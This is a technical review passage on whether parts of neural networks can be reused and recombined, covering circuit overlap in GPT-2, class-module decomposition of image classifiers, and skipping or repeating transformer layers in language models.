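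*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

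To find each circuit, they ran the model on two prompts with different answers, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the prediction changed. They held most of the later components fixed to tell which ones the head affected directly. They then worked backwards from the heads that affect the answer to the heads that affect those. This procedure involves no training, so it has no learned mask that could build a new circuit.

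Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with "mover" heads, which copy a word from the prompt into the answer. They differ in the middle. For names, three "inhibition" heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, which leaves the other name as the answer. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about. Among the most important 2% of heads, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same for both tasks.

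GPT2-Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active on these questions, but they spread their attention over both the right and wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that directly lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

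This experiment is not a usable repair, because it requires knowing which colours are wrong. The fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because it makes the model less likely to output whatever the head is pointed at. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. They alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads responded as they do in the name task, attending less to the wrong colours and as much or more to the right one. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works even in a task where the model does not normally use it well.

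Merullo and colleagues picked the colour task because its strategy looked similar to the name task's, so 78% is not typical. They also examined a task about choosing a later year, where 4 of the 18 components also served the colour task and 3 served the name task. Of the 16 components for naming a country's capital, 4 served both the colour and name tasks, and all 4 were mover heads.

The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Five of the ten heads for names in GPT2-XL still did the same kind of work on colour questions, but were not among the most important for that task. A model with more heads can follow the same procedure in both tasks without using the same parts.

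### Overlap without a shared subtask

Two circuits can also overlap because both contain parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks in five language models with up to about four billion weights. The tasks included addition, logic, the name task and school science questions. For each example, they ranked the model's attention heads and plain layers of neurons by estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

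Removing a task's circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But removing another task's circuit did about as much damage. With one method of estimating importance, removing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the one model that Li and Subramani examined closely, most components common to all tasks were plain layers of neurons, and the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles.

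Individual neurons showed the opposite pattern to heads and layers, which were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. But on a typical example, only about 4% of the important neurons recurred in at least half of the task's examples, compared with around 80% to 90% for heads and layers. A reusable module would have to be both specific to its task and consistent across examples.

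This means a high overlap is uninformative without a comparison to unrelated tasks. For example, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares 200 circuits for individual facts in GPT-2 Large and finds that they overlap much more than random sets of the same size, but general-purpose components could produce the same result. This problem doesn't overturn the results of Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads in the two circuits they compared and found little overlap with the year and capital tasks.

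Two tasks that use the same part don't always use it for the same function, so it also helps to check what the part does in each. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of their attention heads of one type, and these heads produced the same outputs under both styles. Heads that served different tasks often produced different outputs for each.

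A part that two tasks share may not perform the subtask of interest. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that attention heads selected on problems written in symbols also influenced the answers to problems written in ordinary language. Both kinds of problem required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or might only prepare the answer. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that a common format for inputs and outputs encouraged sharing in small networks.

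### Joining two circuits

If circuits are modules, researchers might be able to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in *Circuit Compositions* with a transformer of 58 million weights that performs ten operations on strings of symbols. For the string A B C, "copy" gives A B C, "repeat" gives A B C A B C, "reverse" gives C B A, and "echo" gives A B C C.

They learned a mask over the neurons' outputs for each operation. When the mask switches off a neuron, it replaces the neuron's output with its average for that operation, which disturbs the network less than a zero would. They tested the method on small transformers whose weights had been compiled from a program, so they knew the correct circuit, and the method recovered every neuron in it. This shows that the method can find a clean circuit where one exists, but not what it would find in a network without one.

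Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 20% to 30%. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because the circuits kept between about 13% and 39% of the neurons, and two random circuits that each kept 30% would overlap by about 18%. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, by 36% to 42%, but they did worse on one another's operations than some pairs with less overlap.

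The results for copying are better evidence of reuse. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The repeat circuit could copy with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat, even though repeating a string only means copying it twice. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a similar one-way relation in protein language models. The circuit for completing approximate repeats also completed exact ones, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully work for approximate ones. In both cases, the harder task seems to use the components for the easier one plus some others.

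Mondorf and colleagues joined two circuits by switching on every neuron in at least one of them. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo a string alone, but the combined circuit did so with 78% accuracy without further training.

However, the full network could already echo almost perfectly, and joining circuits switches more of that network back on. Mondorf and colleagues compared the joined circuit with its two parts, but not with a repeat circuit enlarged by the same number of random neurons. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 78% comes from combining these two particular functions. The joined circuit also doesn't run one operation on the result of the other. All its neurons stay in their original places and work in the standard forward pass.

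Joining circuits could also destroy an ability that one of them had separately. When Mondorf and colleagues joined the circuit for repeating a string with the circuit for swapping its ends, accuracy on "reverse" was 56%, compared with 12% and 27% for the separate circuits. But accuracy on "repeat" fell from 86% to zero, even though the joined circuit included every neuron of the repeat circuit.

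## Building new classifiers from class modules

Researchers can also cut an image classifier into one module per class, then assemble some of the modules into a classifier for a different set of classes. This is a more literal form of recomposition than that of Mondorf and colleagues, who joined circuits that stayed in their original places inside one network. Suppose one network recognises the digits 0 to 9 and another the letters A to J. Reading base-twelve numbers, written with the ten digits plus A and B, would normally require training a third network. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) instead took ten modules from a digit network and two from a letter network and ran them side by side, with no further training.

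### Cutting out one class

A module for the digit 3 receives the same image as the full network but outputs only yes or no. Pan and Rajan make it without any training by deleting weights, restoring some of them and merging outputs.

They begin by running up to 1,000 pictures of 3s through the network. A hidden neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the answer for that picture, so they set the weights leading into it to zero. After many pictures, the remaining weights are mostly those the network uses for every 3. They stop when only a tenth of the weights into the output layer are left.

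The resulting network answers "3" to every picture, like a program that always runs a command because the "if" before it is missing. The module also has to recognise when a picture is not a 3, so Pan and Rajan restore the weights leading into neurons that pictures of other digits activate. They then merge the nine outputs for other digits into a single "no" by averaging the weights that lead to them.

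To classify a picture, the new classifier runs every module on it. If exactly one module outputs "yes", the classifier picks that module's class. If several do, or none, it picks the class of the module that gives "yes" the highest probability.

Pan and Rajan tried six variants on 16 small networks, which had one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, letters, clothes or Japanese characters, and each dataset had ten classes. The table gives the average accuracy when all ten modules of a network were recombined. The original networks averaged 89.26%.

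| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Restore weights using very few pictures of other classes (about 10, against 1,000 of the module's own class) | 83.58% |
| Use equal numbers of pictures, with a rule that favours the module's own class | 45.11% |
| Use pictures of other classes first and the module's own class last | 22.93% |
| Use the module's own class first, then restore only the output weights for classes the network is more than 50% sure of | 88.97% |
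| The same, then merge the other outputs into one "no" | 88.94% |
| The same, but first merge the last hidden neurons that serve only other classes | 89.25% |

The variant with the worst accuracy also produced the modules that overlapped least, by 14% or less in 14 of the 16 networks. It processed each module's own class last, which deleted the weights the module needed to reject other classes, so the modules accepted almost every input. The modules from the most accurate variant overlapped by 40% to 75%. To reject an 8, a module for 3 apparently needs many of the same weights as the module for 8.

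With that last variant, the recombined modules were at least as accurate as the original network in 9 of 16 cases. All the digit networks lost accuracy, by up to 2.14 percentage points. The average loss across the 16 networks was 0.01 points. Without one letter network that gained 3.45 points, it would be 0.24 points, which is still small.

### New combinations

Putting all ten modules back together only rebuilds the old classifier, so Pan and Rajan also built two-class classifiers from pairs of modules and compared each one with a new network trained on just those two classes. When both modules came from the same network, 126 of the 180 pairs did at least as well as the new network. The worst failure was on shirts and T-shirts, where the modules scored 52.4%, barely better than random guessing, and the new network scored 84.7%.

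However, such a pair adds no ability the original network lacked. A network that tells ten digits apart can already tell a 3 from an 8 if one ignores its other eight outputs. Taking out two modules would be useful if it gave a smaller network, but these modules were not very small. In the nine networks that lost no accuracy, about a third of a module's connections were inactive on average, so running ten modules side by side uses several times as many connections as the original network.

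Combining modules from different networks does create a new classifier, but it loses more accuracy. Classifiers for one digit and one letter were on average 5.36 points less accurate than newly trained networks, and only 6 of 100 pairs matched them. For digits and Japanese characters, the average drop was 8.28 points. The base-twelve classifier reached 83.40% accuracy, compared with 91.45% for a network trained on all twelve classes.

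A likely reason is that a module for 3 was built to reject other digits, not letters. Some letters also look like digits. The modules for the digit 1 and the letter I scored only 57.0% together.

But resemblance can't explain all of the loss. Accuracy averaged 74% when the digit and letter had the same position in their own networks' lists of classes, such as 0 and A or 9 and J, and 96% for all other pairs of digits and letters. The pairs with Japanese characters show a similar gap. A 9 doesn't look especially like a J, so the procedure for joining or scoring the modules may cause part of the loss.

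Pan and Rajan also replaced single modules in a network with one hidden layer, using the same class's module from a more accurate network with four hidden layers. This raised accuracy in only 10 of 40 cases and lowered it by 0.76 points on average. In a separate test, however, a good module for the digit 5 improved a network trained on too few 5s. A better module can lower overall accuracy because the vote compares probabilities from two networks that were not trained to put them on the same scale.

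In *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), Rajan's laboratory describes these modules as reusable "without retraining while matching the original's accuracy". This is fair for modules combined only with others from their own network, but not for the base-twelve classifier.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

The method can't be applied directly to convolutional networks. Each kernel scans the whole image, so deleting one of its weights changes the output everywhere, including at positions needed to recognize a class. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) keep the kernels unchanged and record which positions in each layer's output to switch off.

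Across nine networks, putting all the modules back together lowered accuracy by 1.77 points on average. Pairs of modules from the same network were 2.5 points more accurate than newly trained two-class networks, while pairs from different networks were 12.06 points less accurate. That gap shrank to 7.63 points when Pan and Rajan adjusted each module using images of the class it would now have to reject. The improvement supports the explanation that modules fail on classes they have never had to reject, but it required adapting each module to its new partner instead of reusing it unchanged.

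Recurrent networks raise a different problem, because they use the same weights at every step of the input. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* compares modules that use one selection of neurons throughout with modules that use a separate selection for each step. Recombining the modules lowered accuracy by an average of 25.8 points with a single selection and 0.74 points with separate selections. Most of the loss was in networks that give an answer at every step, such as one that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech. In these networks, a neuron that matters for verbs at the second word may not matter for verbs at the fifth.

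New combinations of these modules were 2.38 points less accurate on average than networks trained for the purpose, and replacing a module reduced accuracy by 7.16 points.

### One mask per class

*Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki, 2021) finds class modules by learning one weight mask for each class of a trained network, using the scoring method of Ramanujan and colleagues.

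A masked digit network still has ten outputs, so each module also gets a small "grafting layer" that converts all ten into a yes or a no for the module's class. In the module for 3, a strong output for 8 can therefore count as evidence against 3. The grafting layer is trained along with the mask and stays unchanged when modules are later combined.

If each mask were free to pick the best weights for its own class, different masks would pick mostly different weights, and a classifier built from several of them would be large. Kingetsu and colleagues therefore add a term to the training error that rewards overlap:

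total error = classification error + α · average of |s − s̄|

Here s is the score of a weight in one module, s̄ is the average score of the same weight across all modules after the previous pass through the data, and α controls the strength of the term. The term averages the difference between s and s̄ over all the weights. A weight that scores 0.9 for one class and 0.3 on average contributes 0.6, so training pulls its score towards the average unless the weight helps with that class.

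Kingetsu and colleagues measured the effect in a digit network with one hidden layer, using masks that each kept 10% of the weights. Two random masks would together cover about 19% of the network. The two learned masks covered 17.5% without the extra term and 12.2% with it, so the term increased the share of their weights that they had in common from a quarter to more than three quarters. They also tried starting all the masks from the same scores, which made almost no difference.

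### Following one picture through the new classifier

This digit network has 784 input pixels, 49 hidden neurons and ten outputs, with about 38,900 weights in total. Each of its ten masks keeps about 3,900 of them. To build a classifier that only distinguishes 3s from 8s, one keeps every weight that appears in at least one of the masks for 3 and 8 and deletes the rest. With the overlap term, about 4,700 weights remain.

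Suppose the classifier receives a picture of a 3. The computer applies the mask for 3, runs the pixels through the remaining weights, and gets ten outputs. The grafting layer for 3 converts these into a probability that the picture shows a 3, say 0.96. The computer then repeats the process on the same pixels with the mask and grafting layer for 8, which might give a probability of 0.15 for 8. The classifier answers 3 because its probability is higher.

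The vote has no option for "neither". A picture of a 5 might get 0.10 from one module and 0.20 from the module for 8, and the classifier would label it an 8.

The two modules share storage, but each runs alone on the original picture, and the computer then compares their probabilities. This avoids the interference that Mondorf and colleagues found between joined circuits, but it takes one run for each class.

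### How well the masked modules work

Kingetsu and colleagues tested each digit module on all ten classes. With masks that kept 10% of the weights, the modules scored between 92% and 99.6% on their own class and about 44% to 46% on most others.

A score of 44% is what a module that perfectly recognizes a different digit would get. In the test for 7, half the pictures showed a 7 and the other half showed the other nine digits in roughly equal numbers. A perfect module for 0 outputs "no" for every 7, which counts as wrong. It also outputs "no" for the other half, which counts as right, except for the one picture in nine that shows a 0. Its score is therefore 1/2 × 8/9, or 44.4%. The result shows that the modules respond to a single class, as they were trained to do.

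Kingetsu and colleagues also recombined all ten modules and compared the accuracy with Pan and Rajan's results. The table uses the last of the six variants above for Pan and Rajan's method.

| Hidden layers | Digits, learned masks | Digits, older method | Clothes, learned masks | Clothes, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.47% | 94.90% | 84.63% | 85.85% |
| 2 | 95.92% | 96.82% | 85.44% | 87.56% |
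| 3 | 96.61% | 96.33% | 86.30% | 87.10% |
| 4 | 96.75% | 96.75% | 86.42% | 87.95% |

Kingetsu and colleagues' method was more accurate than this variant in only two of eight cases, although they write that it is more accurate in most cases. The older method did better on all four clothes networks. The new method's advantages are that its modules are much smaller and that it works with convolutional networks. In larger networks with harder pictures, a strong overlap term reduced the number of weights but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Learning the masks also takes longer as the number of classes grows.

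### What has been recombined?

Kingetsu and colleagues' method first requires training the masks and the grafting layers. Once the ten modules exist, anyone can immediately make a classifier for any subset of the digits without retraining, as they say.

This training may add skill as well as isolate it. The recombined one-layer digit network reached 96.47%, while Pan and Rajan's original network of the same design reached 94.91%. Kingetsu and colleagues describe the grafting layer as a form of fine-tuning that can outperform the original network on a single class. Mask training can also find a working classifier among random weights, and Kingetsu and colleagues report no control with untrained networks. The older method gives better evidence about what the original network contained, because it only deletes, restores and averages existing weights.

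The two methods also treat overlap between modules in opposite ways. Pan and Rajan count low overlap as a success because it suggests that the modules are distinct, while Kingetsu and colleagues train for high overlap because it saves space. If two modules share more than three quarters of their weights, removing one module's weights would very probably disable the other, even if the modules can be recombined successfully.

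A more basic limitation is that cutting a network by class doesn't separate the steps of its computation. Each module contains a complete path from pixels to answer, and no module uses the output of another. In contrast, the parts that Shi and colleagues recombined to compute a(a + b) do perform steps. The same function can also be split into a² + ab, which needs a squaring, a multiplication and an addition. In both forms, the result of one part becomes the input of another. Class modules usefully show that whole recognisers can be selected and compared, but they provide little evidence about whether the steps inside a recogniser work in a new order.

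### Training a network to come apart

*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) sorts methods by whether they introduce modules before, during or after training. The methods above cut up networks after ordinary training, which does not encourage a network to keep its classes apart. Qi and colleagues instead encourage this separation during training by penalizing low cohesion and high coupling.

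To apply these penalties, they attach a small "mask generator" to each convolutional layer, which selects the kernels to use for each picture. After training, a module keeps the kernels that the generators selected for at least about 90% of the pictures in its class. They then discard the generators.

This produces small modules, but joining them takes more training. Qi and colleagues merge the kernels of the chosen modules, add a new output layer with random weights, and train the result for about five passes through images of the chosen classes. The merged network keeps 34% of the kernels on average for two classes and 83% for all ten, so the reduction in size mostly disappears with many classes.

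Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, tried to remove the need for this last round of training. Their method, called MODA, has no mask generators. It acts directly on the activity of each layer by adding three terms to the usual training error:

total error = classification error + α · affinity loss + β · dispersion loss + γ · compactness loss

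The affinity loss is high when pictures of the same class activate different neurons, and the dispersion loss is high when pictures of different classes activate the same ones. Both use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. If two neurons respond to one cat with (2, 0) and to another with (4, 0), the similarity is 1 and the affinity loss is low. If they respond to a dog with (0, 3), the similarity between the dog and either cat is 0 and the dispersion loss is low. The compactness loss is the total activity, so it pushes the activity of neurons that contribute little towards zero.

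After training, the module for a class consists of the neurons that are active for at least 90% of its training pictures. Ngo and colleagues merge modules from the same network layer by layer, including each shared neuron once. The merged network has one output per chosen class and classifies a picture in a single run. Unlike the masks of Kingetsu and colleagues, these modules operate at the same time.

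Ngo and colleagues compared MODA with the method of Qi and colleagues and with two tools, GradSplitter and INCITE, that split networks into modules after ordinary training. The table shows results for VGG16, a convolutional network, on two standard datasets of small colour images. Accuracy is the average over classifiers for many subsets of the classes, none of them retrained after their modules were joined. Module size is the share of the original network's weights that one module keeps.

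| Method | Accuracy, 10-class collection | Module size, 10-class collection | Accuracy, 100-class collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary training | 95.2% | 100% | 78.2% |
| MODA | 94.5% | 2.7% | 78.2% |
| Mask generators | 47.9% | 52.2% | 6.8% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 52.0% | 39% |

Qi and colleagues designed their mask generator method to include retraining, but Ngo and colleagues left it out to see how good the modules were by themselves. The comparison shows that these modules depend on retraining, but not how accurate they would be in normal use. The modules are large because mask generators only divide convolutional layers, and more than half of this network's weights are in other layers.

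GradSplitter shows that special training isn't always necessary. Its modules came from an ordinary network, needed no retraining, and were slightly more accurate than MODA's on the collection with ten classes. But they were over 20 times as large and failed on the collection with 100 classes. Training for modularity therefore seems to matter more as the number of classes grows. This training took about a third longer than ordinary training and lowered the full network's accuracy by only 0.2 points on average.

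MODA's modules are separate mainly near the end of the network. In VGG16 with ten classes, pairs of modules shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in the last three. The early layers detect edges and textures that every class needs, so the modules still share these layers even when the network is trained to be split by class.

In some networks, this common stage makes up almost the whole network. When Ngo and colleagues trained ResNet18, another convolutional network, on 100 classes of larger photographs, each module kept at least 98% of the weights. Classifiers built from these modules were about as accurate as the whole network, but they also contained nearly all of its weights. VGG16 modules for the same photographs kept only 8% to 9%, so the result depends on the architecture as well as the training.

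MODA avoids retraining only when all the modules come from one network. To move a module into a different network, Ngo and colleagues add a layer that puts the two sets of outputs on a common scale, and they train that layer for three to five passes through the data.

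## Skipping and repeating blocks of layers

Whole transformer layers test recomposition more directly than class modules do, because each layer does only part of the computation and passes its output to the next. Rearranging them also requires no learned mask or extra layer trained to join the parts, only a change to the list of layers that the computer runs. In the simplest experiments, researchers make one change to this list and keep it for every input.

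### Why a layer can work with unfamiliar input

In a network without a residual stream, each layer's output replaces the one before it. Layer 6 was trained only on the output of layer 5, so skipping layer 5 gives it input in an unfamiliar format. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so skipping layer 5 removes only that layer's addition, and layer 6 still receives those of the earlier layers.

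A shared stream also favors a common format across layers, since later layers have to be able to use whatever an earlier one adds. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare the layers to painters on an assembly line who pass along one canvas, each adding a few strokes or none. They suspect that the common format comes from the residual connections, but they did not test this by rearranging a network without them.

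Repeating a layer causes a different problem. The first pass turns the stream x into x + f(x), and the second adds f(x + f(x)). If these two updates are similar, the layer changes the stream about twice as much as it did in training, and later layers may receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

### Rearranging the middle of a language model

Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. Skipping one of the first layers was catastrophic, but skipping a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour did little harm. They also compared the streams that layers output in the 40-layer version of the model. The middle layers' streams closely resembled one another, while those of the first four layers and the last one or two differed from the rest. This makes sense if the first layers convert tokens into the common format and the last ones convert the result into a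 prediction of the next token, jobs that no middle layer can do.

They then rearranged longer stretches of the middle layers. The table shows each change on an imaginary seven-layer model whose middle is layers 2 to 4. The change that harmed Llama2-7B most is at the top.

| Change to the middle layers | Layers run |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6 |
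| Skip them | 0, 1, 5, 6 |
| Run them in parallel on the same input and average the results | 0, 1, (2, 3 and 4 together), 5, 6 |
| Reverse them | 0, 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, 6 |
| Shuffle them | for example 0, 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6 |
| Run them in parallel, then feed the average back in, three times in all | 0, 1, (2, 3 and 4 together) × 3, 5, 6 |

Running layers in reverse order worked better than skipping them, so a layer can still contribute when its input comes from a different layer than it did in training. All of these changes reduced accuracy, though, and the loss grew with the number of layers affected. Running layers two or three times in Llama2-7B also made it perform worse than the unmodified model.

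Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced the model's performance to chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. This is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If the only problem were the loss of the other layers' functions, the copies should have done no worse than skipping those layers. They did much worse because running one layer repeatedly pushed the residual stream outside the range that the later layers could process.

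The changes lowered scores most on school maths problems (the GSM8K collection) and science exam questions, and less on tests of common sense. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gently on every benchmark except the maths problems. In one example, the altered model set up the right sums for a shopping bill but then worked out 42 × 3 as 142. Sun and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning depends more on the order of the layers than common-sense tasks do. But some of the difference may come from the form of the test. A maths answer requires the model to write many tokens, and one mistake can make the answer wrong, whereas small errors can leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged. The science questions were multiple-choice and were still among the worst affected, so the form of the test can't be the whole explanation.

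This tolerance also varies between models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B, which is about the same size, performed worse than the other two when its layers were reordered. Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in BERT-Large, an older language model, but its standard test includes fine-tuning, during which the model could adapt to the changes.

### Running seven layers twice

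*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a case where repeating layers helped. Ng modified Qwen2-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, so that the output of layer 51 went back to layer 45 and passed through the same seven layers again before continuing to layer 52. In mid-2024, the modified model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with downloadable weights on six benchmarks.

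To find the block, Ng tried every pair of start and end layers and scored each version on two small sets of questions, one of hard arithmetic and one about people's feelings in social situations. Repeating a single layer almost never helped, but repeating certain longer blocks did. Ng concluded that training forms circuits of several layers that work only as a whole, so repeating one layer repeats only one step of a circuit.

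The search never used the leaderboard's benchmarks, so the result there isn't just a lucky pick from many candidates. But a rank depends on the starting model as well as the change, so it doesn't isolate what the second run contributed.

Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeated the search on a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Ng also tried combinations of several blocks and single layers repeated up to eight times. The search still used only 16 questions of each kind, but Ng retested 397 of the best candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. Four of them offered the best trade-off between extra layers and higher scores. The gains below are in points out of 100.

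| Layers run twice | Extra computation | Gain in arithmetic | Gain on social scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| 31 to 33 | 4.7% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| 30 to 34 | 7.8% | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 26 to 33 | 12.5% | 2.8 | 10.1 |

Ng reads this as confirmation of a small circuit around layers 30 to 34. But in the first row, layer 33 alone produced 94% of the largest gain on social scenarios, which should not happen if the block works only as a whole.

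The two sets of questions also gave very different results. On the 16 social scenarios, no single layer raised the score by more than 1.3 points, however often Ng repeated it. On the 139 scenarios, running layer 33 twice raised it by 9.5. Layers 24 to 34 were the best single block in the search, with a combined gain of 21 points, but on the larger sets at least one smaller block did better, and no block on the list above gained more than 12.9. Small sets of questions can evidently miss a useful layer and exaggerate the gain from a useful block, which weakens the original finding that single layers almost never help.

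### Taking smaller steps

Simply repeating a block of layers, as Ng did, usually makes a model worse. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran a block of layers three times in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, and tried every pair of start and end layers. Every version scored below the unmodified model on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and some scored close to chance.

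Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain this by treating a block as one step along a path. If g(x) is the block's output, the step is F(x) = g(x) − x. Running the block K times takes K full steps, which carries the stream well past the point where the later layers expect it. They instead take K smaller steps:

x ← x + F(x)/K

Suppose the stream is a single number, 8, and the block adds half of its input. One normal pass gives 12, and a second full pass gives 18. If each pass instead adds half its usual amount, two passes give 10 and then 12.5, which is close to the 12 that the later layers were trained to receive. Chen and colleagues then mix this result with the block's normal output, which brings it closer to 12.

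The argument for small steps is that they follow the path more accurately, as they do when a computer solves a differential equation. However, the later layers were trained on the result of one big step, not on the path's true end point, so this accuracy may not help them. In a toy network that Chen and colleagues built as an illustration, the average error was 0.015 with no repetition, 2.88 with two plain passes and 0.36 with two half-steps, so the half-steps avoided most of the damage but were still worse than leaving the network alone.

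The results were better in real language models. Chen and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose by more than 0.3 percentage points in 27 of them, stayed within 0.3 points in 12 and fell in the other six. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. These figures are biased upward because they come from the best configuration for each family of models. Chen and colleagues also ran a less biased test on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with the layers and the method fixed in advance. Their main method raised accuracy on all eight benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

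Lys and colleagues kept the residual stream in range by averaging the results of successive passes with the block's normal output. This raised Gemma 2-2B from 68.75% to 69.53% on WinoGrande and from 25.02% to 26.00% on school maths problems, but both gains were smaller than the standard errors of about 1.3 and 1.2 points. They had also used WinoGrande scores to choose which layers to repeat. The larger Gemma model mostly gained a few tenths of a point or less, and Llama 3-8B gained on some benchmarks and lost on others.

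The difference between full and small steps is clearest in Qwen3-8B. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, found that repeating seven of the model's middle layers in full steps reduced its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 76.3% to 54.0%. When they repeated the same layers in small steps, with one extra repeat inside the block, the score changed no more than it normally varies between runs.

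### Do the useful blocks have fixed edges?

Sukthanker and Cameron repeated a seven-layer window of Qwen3-8B using small steps, and moved the window through the model two layers at a time. Repeating windows that started in the first seven layers broke the model. Windows that started between layers 8 and 16 helped, and later ones made no difference or did harm. This wide range is hard to explain with a single indivisible seven-layer circuit, because moving the window by two layers would cut the circuit and should lose the benefit.

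The sweep in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, partly prompted by Ng's first post, used plain repetition on the same model. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gave the largest gain on six subjects from MMLU-Pro. In addition to the boundary at layer 6, there was one at layer 25, after which the model again tolerated skipping. The same boundaries appeared when the researchers compared predictions read directly from each layer's stream.

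Some edges are therefore real, but two edges in a stack of 36 layers divide the model into a beginning, a middle and an end, much as in Llama2, without marking out a particular circuit inside the middle. Layers 18 to 22 are also the best of 666 possible blocks on one set of questions, and the researchers call the result correlational and limited to one model.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a block works only as a whole by comparing two ways of repeating it. The first runs the whole block twice, so layers 12 and 13 run in the order 12, 13, 12, 13. The second runs each layer twice before moving on, as in 12, 12, 13, 13. If the block worked only as a whole, the first way should be clearly better. In ordinary transformers the two were about equally good. In mixtures of experts the second was usually better, because rerunning the whole block made the routers pick different experts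 each time. On one set of science questions, for example, the mixture-of-experts model Moonlight lost 1.45 points with the first way and gained 0.51 with the second.

The width of the block matters. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeating the middle four layers in small steps raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, while repeating the middle six lowered it by 0.82. The six-layer block may cut across a unit, or it may have done worse because a wider block moves the stream further at each step.

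The best layers to repeat are not always in the middle. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) gained from repeating early attention layers. They repeated only the attention part, so their result doesn't strictly contradict the collapse of whole blocks near the start of Qwen3-8B, but it is evidence against the idea that only circuits in the middle can run twice. Sukthanker and Cameron also found that the best location depends on the model. They scored windows of layers by how well the model predicted text when they were repeated. In the Qwen3.5 base models with 4 and 9 billion weights, which had not yet been trained to reason at length, their search favoured a window at the very start, and repeating windows in the middle made predictions worse.

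### A part that training already repeats

In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained to repeat its layers would tolerate one more repeat. The model has two stacks of layers, L and H, which its standard forward pass runs in the order LLLHLLLH. They changed this order without changing any weights.

| Order | Science questions (multiple choice) | School maths problems (written answers) |
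|---|---|---|
| LLLHLLLH, as in training | 79.95% | 86.73% |
| LLHLLH | 70.82% | 81.12% |
| LLLLLHLLLLLH | 80.38% | 84.38% |
| LLLHLLLHLLLH | 74.83% | 0.53% |
| LLLH | 11.09% | 0.00% |

More runs of L made little difference on the science questions and slightly lowered the maths score. A third run of H left the model unable to write out an answer, even though the third and fourth rows of the table use the same total number of runs. The H stack therefore passes the test of reuse by design but fails the test of recomposition, because training it to run twice in one particular arrangement did not make it usable in arbitrary arrangements.

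The measured effect also depends heavily on the type of test. With three runs of H, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues measured an average loss of 7.1 points on multiple-choice tasks and 85.7 points on tasks with written answers. This may help explain why plain repetition of middle layers in Qwen3-8B appeared to help on MMLU-Pro but do severe harm on MATH-500, though the two experiments also repeated different layers.

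Other kinds of training may make repetition safer. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating middle blocks consistently helps models that grew deeper during training. However, the models in those experiments also ran a block in a loop near the end of training, so the gains required some training for repetition.

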